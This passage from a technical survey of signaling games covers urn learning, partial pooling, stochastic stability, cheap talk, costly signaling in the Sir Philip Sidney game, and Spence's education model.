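When the sender uses A and B in the same proportions in both states, the signals carry no information and $Q$ is 0. $Q$ is 1/4 at one signaling system and −1/4 at the other. At any other value, learning on average moves $Q$ further from zero. This rules out cycles, so $Q^2$ must settle at 0 or 1/16.

It remains to show that $Q^2$ does not settle at 0. The pooling points are unstable, but without randomness the learners could in principle stay at one. However many rounds $n$ have passed, the randomness in later rounds is still enough to shift $Q$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Once $Q$ has shifted that far, it moves away from zero on average, and there is a fixed positive probability that it never comes back. Because this holds for every $n$, the probability that $Q^2$ settles at 0 is zero.

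This argument fails near the edges of the pooling surface, where a signal is almost unused and luck has much less effect. There, Argiento and colleagues compare the process with a Pólya urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball, then returns it with another of the same color. The proportions of the colors settle at random values, but never at 0 or 1. The comparison shows that no state or signal can end up with a zero share of the successes.

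The learners start on top of the ridge, because $Q$ is 0 when every urn has one ball of each kind. Under the replicator equations, a population that starts with every strategy equally common never changes, but the two learners leave the ridge with their first success.

### More than two states

Argiento and colleagues left open whether learners with three states could end at partial pooling. Some of their simulations seemed to end there, but learning was so slow that they could not be sure. Hu and colleagues settled the question for any number of states and signals when the states are equally likely.

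They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges. It can still fall after a particular round. After round 3 in the table, the chance of success is 0.556. Successes that fit the emerging code (state 1 with B, or state 2 with A) have a total probability of 4/9, and either one raises the chance to 0.587. Successes that go against the code have a total probability of 1/9, and either one lowers it to 0.514. The expected chance of success after one more round is therefore about 0.565.

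To describe where learning can end, Hu and colleagues draw a graph with a dot for every state and every signal. A line joins a state to a signal if the two go on succeeding together forever. A graph is a possible limit, with positive probability, if it meets two conditions:

- every dot has at least one line; and
- every connected part of the graph contains only one state or only one signal.

A connected part must therefore be one state paired with one signal, one state with several synonyms, or several states that share one signal.

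The payoff depends only on the number of parts. Suppose a part has only one state. That state occurs with probability $1/N$ and the receiver always acts correctly, so the part adds $1/N$ to the expected payoff. Now suppose that a part has several states that share one signal. Each state occurs with probability $1/N$, and the receiver guesses among them with probabilities that add up to 1. This part also adds $1/N$. A graph with $d$ parts therefore has an expected payoff of

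$$\frac{d}{N}.$$

In the lantern example, one lantern means both "home" and "land", while two lanterns and none both mean "sea". The graph has two parts for three states, so the payoff is 2/3. If there are five states, and two share a signal, another has two signals, and the other two have one signal each, the graph has four parts and the payoff is 4/5. The worst graph that meets the conditions has two parts and a payoff of $2/N$, as in the family of equilibria that Hofbauer and Huttegger described.

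Total pooling never meets the conditions if there are at least two states and two signals. With exactly two states, every possible graph has two parts and a payoff of 1, even with spare signals. This is why *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) calls the case of two states and two signals "very special". With three states, partial pooling is possible even with spare signals, because two states can share one signal while the third uses all the rest.

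Hu and colleagues show that the stable limits of urn learning correspond to Pawlowitsch's neutrally stable strategies, leaving aside those with an unused signal or act. Two individuals who learn this way can therefore get stuck at much the same strategies as an evolving population.

### Why learners get stuck

Both players have to draw a rare ball in the same round to escape partial pooling. Suppose the sender uses signal A in states 1 and 2, and signals B and C equally often in state 3, while the receiver answers A with act 1 half the time and act 2 the other half. The players would do better if they used C for state 2.

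After 3,000 rounds, the sender's urn for state 2 and the receiver's urn for C each contain about 500 balls. If C has never worked for state 2, only one ball in each urn supports that pairing, so it succeeds with probability 1/3 × 1/500 × 1/500, or one in 750,000 per round. As the urns fill, this probability falls roughly inversely with the square of the number of rounds, so the expected number of successes over all future rounds is only about 0.004. The players will probably never succeed with this pairing, and a single success would add only one ball to each urn.

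The receiver's urn for signal A behaves like a Pólya urn, because each success with act 1 or act 2 makes that act more likely next time. The sender's urn for state 3 behaves the same way with signals B and C. Both urns settle at random proportions strictly between 0 and 1, so the learners stop at a random point inside the square of partial pooling equilibria, away from the corners where they could move to a signaling system. A finite population might drift to a corner by chance, but these learners never forget, so their steps become too small to take them there.

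### How likely each limit is, and how long it takes

The theorem does not give the probability of each graph, and a positive probability can be too small to matter. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006), Barrett never saw learners with four states and four signals settle at a payoff of 1/2, although a graph with that payoff meets the theorem's conditions. Barrett conjectured that learners never end below 1/2 if there are at least as many signals as states. The later theorem refutes this, since with five states a two-part graph has a payoff of 2/5 and positive probability, although that outcome could be too rare to appear in any simulation.

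The theorem also gives no convergence times. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), work on how players learn to signal still rarely analyzes the speed of convergence. Learning can be slow because each success moves the shares by about $1/T$, so time in the differential equation advances roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If one stage of learning takes 1,000 rounds, the next stage of the same length in the equation can take several thousand, and the one after that tens of thousands. Even with two equally likely states, where success is certain in the long run, Barrett found that 3 of 1,000 simulated pairs succeeded in fewer than 80% of their first million rounds.

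The theorem also does not show that learning always ends at one of these graphs. Kious and Tarrès (2016) extended the model in *Reinforcement learning in social networks* and wrote that they believed, but could not prove, that the learners always settle at a stable equilibrium. This is hard to prove because a state's or signal's share of the successes can tend to zero even though it keeps succeeding occasionally.

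This gap matters most when the states are not equally likely. Kious and Tarrès show that two states can share a signal in a stable limit only if they have the same probability (or, if payoffs differ, the same probability times payoff). Otherwise, the receiver's urn gains balls for the likelier state faster, and they crowd out the balls for the other state. If every state has a different probability and there are as many signals as states, signaling systems are the only stable limits in which all states and signals stay in use.

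That result does not cover limits in which the rarer state falls out of use. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues with two unequal states, some receivers learned to ignore the signal and always take the act that suits the likelier state. The replicator dynamics can also end in this kind of pooling.

### A rule that makes states compete for signals

A different way of organizing the urns may avoid these traps. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer (2025) presented a model in which the sender has an urn for each signal, filled with balls labeled with states. The sender draws one ball from each urn in a fixed order until a ball matches the current state, then sends that urn's signal. If no ball matches, the sender stays silent and neither player earns anything that round.

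The receiver has an urn for each act, containing balls labeled with signals, and goes through the acts in the same way. After a success, each player adds a matching ball to the urn that led to the choice.

States now compete for signals, which is the important change. Suppose there are nine balls for state 1 with A, and one each for state 1 with B, state 2 with A and state 2 with B. Under the standard rule, a sender in state 2 draws only from the urn for state 2, which contains one A ball and one B ball. The sender therefore picks A half the time, even though A is already well established as a signal for state 1.

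Under the sequential rule, the urn for A contains nine balls for state 1 and one for state 2, so a sender in state 2 uses A only 10% of the time. Otherwise the sender moves on to the urn for B, which has one ball for each state, so overall it sends B 45% of the time and stays silent 45% of the time. As A becomes more successful for state 1, the sender uses it less for anything else. Shearer calls this lateral inhibition. Other models add it separately, for example by removing balls after a failure, but here it follows from how the urns are organized.

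Silence can make the players succeed less often, and Shearer acknowledges that a player who does nothing is not strictly playing a Lewis game. If there is only one signal, the sender learns to use it for whichever state matches the first act on the receiver's list and to stay silent otherwise. If that state occurs 10% of the time, the players succeed only 10% of the time, even if always taking another act would succeed more often. The benefit is that the sender can still learn to use new signals for the other states when those signals become available.

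Shearer states that this rule converges to a signaling system with probability one whenever there are as many signals as states, whatever the state probabilities. But the proof in the appendix assumes that the probability of drawing any particular ball from any particular urn tends to 0 or 1. Shearer writes out the final step only for two states and says that the same argument works for more.

The assumption is strong, because it would also exclude every partial pooling limit that Hu and colleagues found for the standard urns. In each of those limits, some probabilities settle strictly between 0 and 1, such as the receiver's probability of answering a shared signal with act 1. The proof therefore does not show that the sequential rule avoids partial pooling.

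The case for the rule rests more on lateral inhibition and Shearer's simulations. One set of simulations had 10,000 runs with five states, the rarest of which occurred only 1.3% of the time. After 10 million rounds, 99.1% of the pairs had more than a 99.9% chance of success.

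## Small random errors, risk dominance and payoff dominance

Roth-Erev learners can get stuck permanently because their steps keep shrinking. Other learners can still change after a custom is well established, since members of a group may misread a signal, forget the custom or try something new. If these errors never stop, no equilibrium is permanent, because eventually enough of them will happen at once to move the group from one basin of attraction to another. The question is then which equilibrium the group plays most of the time.

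An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the group spends there does not shrink to zero as the rate of random errors goes to zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this idea in 1990. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and a separate paper by Young that year turned it into a method for choosing between equilibria. Unlike the selection-mutation equations, which fix a mutation rate in an infinite population, these models have a finite number of players, so chance can move the whole group.

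### Counting errors

Suppose players normally switch to whatever does best against current play, but each independently errs with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The probability that $k$ particular players all err is $\varepsilon^k$, so when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the likelihood of a change depends mostly on how many errors it requires.

Suppose there are two equilibria, X and Y, and that leaving X takes two errors while leaving Y takes three. The group then leaves X at a rate of order $\varepsilon^2$ and Y at a rate of order $\varepsilon^3$, so in the long run it spends roughly $\varepsilon$ times as long at X as at Y. This ratio goes to zero as errors become rare, so only Y is stochastically stable.

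With more equilibria there are more routes to compare. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, simplified the comparison with measures that Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, sets out as follows:

- The *radius* of an equilibrium is the smallest number of errors that can take the group out of its basin.
- The *coradius* is the number of errors needed to reach the equilibrium from wherever it is hardest to reach.

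If an equilibrium's radius is larger than its coradius, the group spends almost all its time at that equilibrium when errors are rare. The expected wait to reach it is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-c}$, where $c$ is the coradius. Both measures also apply to sets of equilibria.

Ellison also found that a group changes equilibrium faster through several small steps than through one large one. Suppose a change takes three errors and the error rate is 1%. If all three must happen together, the wait is on the order of a million rounds. If the group can rest after each error until the next, each stage takes on the order of a hundred rounds. The modified coradius allows for this by subtracting the radii of the resting places along the way, which here leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

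### An illustration: inform or babble

An invented game shows how this counting can favor silence over communication. The sender can inform, which takes effort and pays off only if the receiver listens, or babble. The receiver can follow the signal or ignore it and do something safe. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follow | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Inform** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Babble** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

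Inform-follow and babble-ignore are both strict equilibria. Inform-follow payoff-dominates babble-ignore because it gives every player a higher payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. At inform-follow, the sender would lose 1 by babbling and the receiver would lose 1 by ignoring, so the product is 1. At babble-ignore, each would lose 3 by deviating, so the product is 9 and babble-ignore risk-dominates.

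There are now 100 players in each role, matched at random. If a share $q$ of receivers follow, informing earns $4q$ on average and babbling earns 3, so informing is better only if more than three quarters of the receivers follow. By the same calculation, following is better only if more than three quarters of the senders inform.

When everyone is at inform-follow, about 25 receivers have to err before senders prefer to babble. If the senders adjust before those receivers correct themselves, the other receivers have reason to stop listening too. Leaving babble-ignore takes about 75 errors, because that many senders must inform before receivers do better by listening. The uninformative equilibrium has a radius of about 75 and a coradius of about 25, so when errors are rare the population spends nearly all its time there, with a payoff of 3 when it could get 4.

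Babble-ignore also has the larger basin of attraction. If players move toward their best response, every population in which fewer than three quarters of senders inform and fewer than three quarters of receivers follow ends at babble-ignore. These populations make up 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of all starting points. Only 1/16 are certain to end at the informative equilibrium. In the remaining 3/8, senders and receivers initially move in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on who adjusts faster. If both adjust at the same rate, 11/12 of all starting points end at babble-ignore.

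The areas 9/16 and 1/16 have the same ratio as the loss products. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) defines risk dominance by comparing these two areas.

The result depends on the safe payoff of 3. With a safe payoff of $s$, the threshold for informing and following is $s/4$. When $s$ is below 2, starting communication takes fewer errors than ending it, so selection switches to inform-follow. For example, with a safe payoff of 1, it takes about 25 errors to start communication and about 75 to end it.

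Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection uses risk dominance but ranks payoff dominance first, so it would still select inform-follow when the safe payoff is 3. The theory picks one equilibrium for every finite game, as an outside expert advising all the players might. *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games* (Mitzkewitz, 2017) applies it to games in which a sender of one of two types either ends the game or sends a signal. If the sender signals, the receiver picks one of two responses without knowing the sender's type.

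That theory also uses small errors. It first solves a version of the game in which players must choose every strategy with some minimum probability, and then lets this probability go to zero. These errors only help the theorist reason about the game, and no player learns from them. Rational players who all accept the theory can go straight to a payoff of 4, while players who learn by trial and error can get there from babble-ignore only if enough of them make the same mistake.

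### Why Lewis games are different

In the inform-or-babble game, a lone informer earns 0 instead of 3. But in a Lewis game where everyone else sends the same signal in every state and always takes the same act, a newcomer who uses a code earns as much as the others.

Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, studied a finite population playing Lewis games with equally likely states. Each individual has a language, which assigns a signal to every state and an act to every signal, and earns the average payoff from talking with everyone else. In each round some individuals revise their language. A reviser copies the most successful language in the population with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and mutates to a random nearby language with probability $\varepsilon$. Fox and colleagues concluded that a population is stochastically stable only if everyone in it uses the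 same efficient language.

Ellison's measures give a short proof for games with as many signals as states. Suppose everyone shares a language that fails in some state. Then at least one signal never leads to success. A mutant can send that signal in the failing state and respond to it with the right act. This changes only choices that were already failing, so the mutant does at least as well as everyone else. Others may therefore copy the mutant, and those who share the new language do better with each other. This step needs only one mutation, and the new language works in one more state.

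A population can thus reach a signaling system through single mutations, with any amount of time between them. Leaving a signaling system takes at least two mutations, because a lone mutant always does worse than the rest of the population. As a set, the signaling systems have a radius of at least 2 and a modified coradius of 1, so the population spends nearly all its time at them. By symmetry, it divides that time equally among the $N!$ signaling systems.

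Fox and colleagues state their theorem for any number of signals, but the argument fails when there are spare signals. Suppose nobody sends signal C, although everyone would answer it with act 1. A mutant who sends C in state 1 gets the right response. If the same mutant would answer C with act 2, it still does as well as everyone else, because nobody else sends C. But if everyone happens to copy this language, they will send C in state 1 and answer it with act 2, which is wrong. A single mutation can therefore make communication worse as well as better.

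Fox and colleagues also use a potential function, which makes the contrast with inform-or-babble clearer. It assigns a number to every combination of strategies so that whenever one player switches strategy, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In their model, the potential is half the population's total payoff, so it is highest at the efficient languages.

The inform-or-babble game also has a potential, but the potential's value is 1 at inform-follow, 3 at babble-ignore and 0 in the other two cells. The potential reflects what players lose by moving alone, so it is highest at the safe equilibrium, babble-ignore, even though the total payoff is higher at inform-follow.

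In simulations by Fox and colleagues with three states and a 1% mutation rate, everyone used the same perfect code after 300 rounds. When they raised the rate to 20%, a population of ten kept moving from one of the six perfect codes to another. They compare this to linguistic drift, the gradual change in the forms of a language.

Pawlowitsch (2007) found a similar advantage in the Moran process, in which one individual at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces another. She assumed weak selection, meaning that success in communication only slightly affects reproduction. A mutant with no effect on reproduction takes over a population of $N$ individuals with probability $1/N$. She found that efficient languages are the only ones that no mutant can replace with probability greater than $1/N$.

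These results are more favorable than those for the replicator dynamics, where partial pooling has its own basin of attraction. This is partly because imitation leaves everyone with the same language, so an inefficient population always has a signal that newcomers can use without lowering their payoff. The proof above works even when some states are more likely than others. In Skyrms's example, by contrast, where one state has a 90% probability, listening lowers the receiver's payoff because the population contains a mixture of senders.

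Such mixtures disappear from the model of Fox and colleagues because errors become rare while the population size stays fixed. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, reports earlier findings that in models of imitation, the population always ends up uniform if errors vanish first, but mixtures can survive if the population becomes large first. The strong result for Lewis games is therefore most convincing for small groups that copy each other closely.

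### Talking before playing

If a safe option keeps players at a poor equilibrium, communication might help them reach a better one. Economists have studied this by adding cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs, before a coordination game. All the original equilibria remain, since players can always ignore the messages, but cheap talk can change which one they reach.

*Efficiency versus Risk Dominance in an Evolutionary Model with Cheap Talk* (Vyrastekova, 2002) analyzes a single population whose members imitate the most successful among them and occasionally err. Before each game, both players send one of $m$ messages. Communicators always send their own favorite message, and they take the action that leads to the efficient equilibrium only if the other player sends the same message. Babblers pick a message at random and always take the same action.

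The inform-or-babble numbers show how this works. Let both players choose between a joint action, which pays 4 if both take it and 0 otherwise, and a safe action, which always pays 3. Suppose everyone babbles and plays safe until a share $x$ of the population become communicators with the same message. When a communicator meets a babbler, their messages match by accident with probability $1/m$, and the communicator then earns 0. Communicators do better than babblers if

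$$4x+(1-x)\left(3-\frac{3}{m}\right)>3,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x>\frac{3}{m+3}.$$

In a population of 100 with two messages, about 60 communicators are needed to take over, but 40 safe babblers are enough to reverse the change, so the inefficient equilibrium still prevails. With four messages, it takes 43 communicators or 57 safe babblers, and with ten, 23 or 77, so the efficient equilibrium prevails in both cases. More generally, Vyrastekova shows that the efficient equilibrium prevails once there are enough messages. The number needed depends on the payoffs, and in some games two are enough.

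How much the number of messages matters varies across other models. According to Vyrastekova's survey of them, Kim and Sobel show that two messages are enough for efficiency when two populations with common interests adjust gradually and keep changing among equally good strategies. If only one side can talk, play moves to that side's preferred strict equilibrium, which in inform-or-babble would be inform-follow. Schlag finds that inefficient outcomes can persist in a single population. Bhaskar finds efficiency when players sometimes mishear messages, but his result relies on an unlimited supply of messages.

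Newcomers can recognize each other at no risk if they find a message that the natives do not use. Vyrastekova's babblers use every message, so relying on a message to identify other newcomers always carries some risk, though less when there are more messages. Her model also leaves out players who send the newcomers' message and then choose the safe action. Cheap talk can therefore restore the efficient outcome, but only under fairly specific assumptions about how the population already talks.

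### When the kind of error matters

Counting errors means treating a disastrous mistake as being as likely as a trivial one. In two common alternatives, mistakes are less likely when they lose more payoff. In the logit model, the probability of an error falls exponentially with the payoff it loses. In the probit model, players see each payoff with normally distributed noise, and the probability of an error falls exponentially with the square of the loss.

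Sandholm proved that all these models select the risk-dominant equilibrium when a single population is matched at random to play a game with two strategies. Staudigl extended this to two equally large populations with equal stakes, meaning that the two roles' incentives respond equally strongly to each other's behavior. The inform-or-babble game meets this condition, so all three models select babble-ignore.

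Unequal stakes can change which equilibrium risk-dominates. Suppose the sender gets 10 from informing if the receiver follows and 0 otherwise, but 7 from babbling either way. The receiver gets 30 from following if the sender informs and 0 otherwise, but 6 from ignoring either way. The informative equilibrium then payoff-dominates. It also risk-dominates, because the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is 3 × 24 = 72, compared with 7 × 6 = 42 at the babbling equilibrium.

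With 100 players in each role, the uninformative equilibrium breaks down if about 20 senders send informative signals, at a loss of 7 each. The informative equilibrium breaks down if about 30 receivers ignore the signal, at a loss of 24 each, or if about 80 senders babble, at a loss of 3 each. The table compares the easiest direct escapes under each model. A higher total means a less likely escape.

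| Error model | Weight of one error | Leaving the uninformative equilibrium | Leaving the informative equilibrium | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 20 | 30 | Informative |
| Logit | loss | 20 × 7 = 140 | 80 × 3 = 240 | Informative |
| Probit | loss squared | 20 × 49 = 980 | 80 × 9 = 720 | Uninformative |

Under probit errors, 80 mild mistakes are more likely than 20 serious ones, so learners can abandon communication even when it is better by both standards. Staudigl's formulas also allow escapes in which both roles err, which lowers the probit totals to about 853 and 710 but doesn't change their order.

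Norman describes a more radical objection, based on a 1996 result by Bergin and Lipman. If error rates can depend in any way on the current state of the population, then for any strict equilibrium, some pattern of errors selects it. Stochastic stability therefore makes no predictions without an assumption about how errors arise. The logit and probit models each include one, and their predictions often agree. Where they disagree, we need evidence about the learners' actual mistakes to know which equilibrium to expect.

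### How long the long run is

Stochastic stability describes what happens eventually, but the wait can be very long. Suppose a population is at the informative equilibrium of the original inform-or-babble game, and each receiver errs in 10% of rounds and corrects the error in the next. Senders prefer babbling only if at least 26 of the 100 receivers err in the same round, which happens about once in 240,000 rounds. If the error rate is 1%, it happens about once in $3\times10^{28}$ rounds. The wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, so with 1,000 receivers and an error rate of 10%, it is around $10^{42}$ rounds.

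The objection is serious because the theory's clearest predictions require very rare errors, and rare errors make the waits longest. A large population that starts in an informative equilibrium could stay there for longer than any period of practical interest, even though that equilibrium is not stochastically stable.

One reply is that people often deal only with their neighbors, as in a model that Ellison proposed in 1993. Suppose senders and receivers alternate around a circle, and each plays with the two people next to them. If one receiver stops listening, the senders on either side expect an average of 2 from informing and 3 from babbling. If they switch to babbling before the receiver starts listening again, the next receivers along have reason to stop listening too, so a single error can end communication around the whole circle. The wait for that first error doesn't grow with the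 population. But this makes only the risk-dominant equilibrium faster to reach, because a single sender who starts informing when everyone else is babbling doesn't get the neighboring receivers to listen.

Intermediate stable states can also shorten the time it takes to move between equilibria. Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, used Ellison's modified coradius to study plants that trade carbon for nutrients with fungi in their roots. They modeled this as a coordination game among plants, in which trading benefits a plant only if enough others trade. In their model, plants sometimes abandon the partnership even when it makes them fitter overall, and later return to it. Most of these changes pass through states in which only some plants trade, because direct jumps are much less likely. The changes also have millions of years in which to occur.

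Other models keep errors common, so learners can leave a basin of attraction without an unlikely combination of errors. This shortens the time they take to leave, but it can also change which equilibrium they reach.

The objection mostly does not apply to Lewis games with as many signals as states. In the model of Fox and colleagues, each improvement needs only one mutation, so the expected wait for a signaling system is of order $1/\varepsilon$ whatever the population size. In inform-or-babble, the number of errors needed grows in proportion to the population, so if everyone meets everyone in a large group and errors are rare, the starting point predicts what an observer will see better than stochastic stability does.

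## Analyses of games in which sender and receiver disagree

In every game discussed so far, even inform-or-babble, the sender and receiver have the same favorite outcome. When their interests conflict, a sender can gain by misleading the receiver, and a receiver who is misled too often does better to ignore the signal. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman describe how this could happen in courtship. Females prefer high-quality males, so high-quality males evolve a conspicuous trait. Low-quality males then evolve the same trait, females evolve to ignore it, and it stops carrying information.

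In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed what is known as the handicap principle, that a signal can stay honest even when sender and receiver disagree if it is so burdensome to send that only some senders find it worthwhile.

When sender and receiver disagree, the average payoff no longer has to rise under the replicator dynamics, so the population may never settle. Huttegger and Zollman report that Elliott Wagner found chaos in a game of the most extreme kind, where the two never agree about which act is best. In it, partial communication emerged and later broke down.

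### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith introduced the best-known model of the handicap principle, the Sir Philip Sidney game, in 1991. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version in which a child knows whether it is needy or healthy and can send a costly signal or stay silent. Its parent sees only the signal and decides whether to give it food. The values below are invented for illustration.

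| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | probability that the child is needy | 0.3 |
| $a$ | what a needy child loses without the food | 0.9 |
| $b$ | what a healthy child loses without the food | 0.4 |
| $d$ | what the parent loses by giving | 0.3 |
| $k$ | relatedness | 0.5 |
| $c$ | cost of the signal to the child | varies |

Each player starts with a fitness of 1 and loses the amounts that apply. Because relatives share genes, a player's payoff is its own fitness plus $k$ times the other's. The parent gains from feeding a needy child, since $ka = 0.45$ is more than the 0.3 it loses by giving up the food, but not from feeding a healthy one, since $kb = 0.2$ is less than 0.3. The child counts the parent's loss as only $kd = 0.15$, so it wants the food in either condition and disagrees with the parent only when it is healthy.

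In the honest equilibrium the child signals only when needy, and the parent gives only after a signal. A needy child must find the signal worth its cost and a healthy child must not, which requires

$$b-kd \;\le\; c \;\le\; a-kd.$$

With the example values, $c$ must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Strictly inside that range the equilibrium is strict, and so an attractor.

The game also has pooling equilibria, in which the child never signals. If need is rare, the parent always keeps the food, and if need is common (above 40% in the example), the parent always gives it. These equilibria are not strict, because when the child never signals, a parent who would respond to a signal does just as well as one who would not.

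Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann pointed out in 1997 that both players can prefer pooling to honesty. In the example, if 60% of children are needy and the signal cost is 0.3, unconditional giving raises the child's average payoff by 0.28 and the parent's by 0.05 compared with the honest equilibrium. The parent gains because giving food to healthy children reduces its payoff by less than the signals did. In *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025), most reinforcement learners learned to transfer the food without a signal as long as the parameters stayed within a certain threshold.

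### How often honesty evolves

Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, summarize their analysis of this game under the replicator dynamics. The pooling equilibria are stable, and almost all nearby populations end at one of them. In simulations where interests conflict substantially, pooling has a larger basin of attraction than honesty, even though honesty is the only strict equilibrium. In some cases, fewer than 20% of random starting populations became honest. Pooling can be a problem even when parent and child are clones with no conflict, especially if need is very likely or very unlikely.

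These results might have depended on the chosen parameters, so Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 sets of parameters at random from those that allow an honest equilibrium. They ran each resulting game from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, the honest equilibrium had an extremely small basin of attraction. Its basin was largest when the signal's cost was low.

The cost has this effect because it keeps children silent when few parents respond. Suppose that nobody signals and a share $y$ of parents would give after a signal. A needy child gains from signaling only if

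$$y\,(a-kd) > c.$$

With a cost of 0.3, more than 40% of parents must already be responsive before signaling is worth its cost. With a cost of 0.7, the figure is 93%. Huttegger and Zollman argue that the handicap principle therefore replaces one puzzle with another, since the cost that sustains honesty by deterring liars also makes honesty unlikely to evolve.

However, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* shows that the cost to honest senders doesn't affect whether honesty is stable, and that an honest signal can even benefit its sender directly. This isn't apparent in the Sidney game because signaling costs both kinds of child the same amount. If the signal cost a healthy child 0.3 and a needy child nothing, healthy children would still have no reason to lie, and a needy child would gain by signaling as soon as any parents responded.

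### Partly honest equilibria

When the signal costs less than $b-kd$, the honest equilibrium disappears, because healthy children gain by imitating needy ones. If the parent would keep the food when it knows nothing about the child, a hybrid equilibrium takes its place, in which needy children always signal, healthy children sometimes signal, and parents only sometimes respond.

With a signal cost of 0.1, two calculations fix the mixture. Healthy children must be indifferent between signaling and silence, so parents must respond with probability

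$$y^*=\frac{c}{b-kd}=\frac{0.1}{0.25}=0.4.$$

Parents must be indifferent between giving and not giving after a signal, which happens when 40% of signaling children are needy. Since 30% of all children are needy, healthy children must signal 9/14 of the time (about 64%). A signal raises the probability of need from 30% to 40%, while a child who doesn't signal is certainly healthy.

The parent gains nothing from this information, because after a signal it is indifferent between giving and not giving, so it would do equally well by never giving. Needy children benefit, because they get food 40% of the time instead of never.

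Kane and Zollman repeated their simulations with 1,000 random games that have a hybrid equilibrium. Populations reached this equilibrium much more often than populations in the earlier sample reached honesty, and they reached it most often when costs were low but not tiny. As the cost approaches zero, $y^*$ does too, and the hybrid equilibrium merges with the pooling equilibrium.

The two samples contain different games, so Kane and Zollman also analyzed games in which the child can choose between a low-cost signal and a high-cost one. These games have both an honest equilibrium, which uses the high-cost signal, and a hybrid equilibrium, which uses the low-cost one. In the vast majority of 1,000 random games, the hybrid equilibrium had the larger basin of attraction. The honest equilibrium had the larger basin only when the high-cost signal cost little more than the minimum needed for honesty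 and the low-cost signal cost almost nothing.

This could explain why field studies have often found informative animal signals that cost very little. Those findings do not yet show that animals are at hybrid equilibria, which can look like honest signaling with some noise. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues that did find partly informative communication among people.

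### Circling without settling

A population near a hybrid equilibrium tends to circle it. When most children are honest and few parents respond, parents who do respond fare better, so their share grows. Once more than 40% respond, healthy children gain by lying, and liars spread. When lying becomes too common, parents do better to ignore the signal. As fewer respond, healthy children come to lose more by lying than they gain, so honesty becomes common again and the cycle repeats.

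Let $h$ be the share of children who always signal, while the rest signal only when needy. Let $y$ be the share of parents who give after a signal, while the rest never give. With the example values, the replicator equations are

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=0.175\,h(1-h)\,(y-0.4),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-0.07\,y(1-y)\left(h-\tfrac{9}{14}\right).$$

As the population moves, the following quantity stays constant:

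$$0.045\ln h+0.025\ln(1-h)+0.07\ln y+0.105\ln(1-y).$$

It is highest at the hybrid equilibrium and falls in every direction. Since it stays constant along a path, the path circles the equilibrium and returns to its starting point without getting any closer.

The hybrid equilibrium still predicts the population's averages over a full cycle. Since $y$ returns to its starting value, its rises and falls must cancel out, which requires $h$ to average exactly 9/14. By the same reasoning, $y$ averages 0.4. Children who never signal become less common over each cycle, because a needy child does better by signaling when the average response rate is 40%. The population therefore doesn't move to pooling, although the signal is much more reliable at some points in the cycle than at others.

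A tiny change to the equations can turn closed loops into spirals toward the hybrid or away from it. Mutation pushes both shares back toward the middle, which in these two equations turns the loops into inward spirals, so the population settles close to the hybrid. Kane and Zollman report that Huttegger and Zollman found hybrids to be more important when they added mutation to a similar game.

Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, found that populations of simulated individuals could reach hybrid equilibria and stay there under a range of signal costs. They were testing whether chance would instead knock small populations off their loops and into pooling.

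### Education as a signal

Hybrid equilibria are also important in Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. A worker's ability is 1 or 2, and only the worker knows which. Education doesn't affect productivity, but an amount $e$ of it costs the less able worker $e$ and the more able worker $e/2$. Employers try to pay each worker what the worker is worth. The game has infinitely many equilibria, some pooling, some separating (more able workers get educated and others don't) and some hybrid.

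In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner (2013) simplified the job-market signaling game to one available level of education. The employer's payoff is minus the squared error in the wage. If half of all workers are able, the average payoffs are as follows, with the worker's first.

| | Employers ignore education | Employers reward education |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody gets educated** | 3/2, −1/4 | 1, −1/2 |
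| **Only able workers do** | 3/2 − e/4, −1/4 | 3/2 − e/4, 0 |
| **Everybody does** | 3/2 − 3e/4, −1/4 | 2 − 3e/4, −1/2 |

Employers who ignore education pay everyone 1.5, and those who reward it pay educated workers 2 and uneducated workers 1. Pooling, in the top left cell, is always a strict equilibrium. If $e$ is between 1 and 2, separation is a strict equilibrium too. If $e$ is below 1, less able workers gain by getting educated whenever employers reward it, so a hybrid equilibrium replaces separation. At $e = 0.5$, all able workers and half of the less able workers get educated, and half of the employers reward education.

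Wagner studied the game under the replicator dynamics and under the best-response dynamics, in which a few individuals at a time switch to the strategy with the highest current payoff. When pooling and separation are strict equilibria, they are attractors under both dynamics. The hybrid equilibrium is an attractor under the best-response dynamics, but under the replicator dynamics nearby populations circle it, as in the Sidney game.

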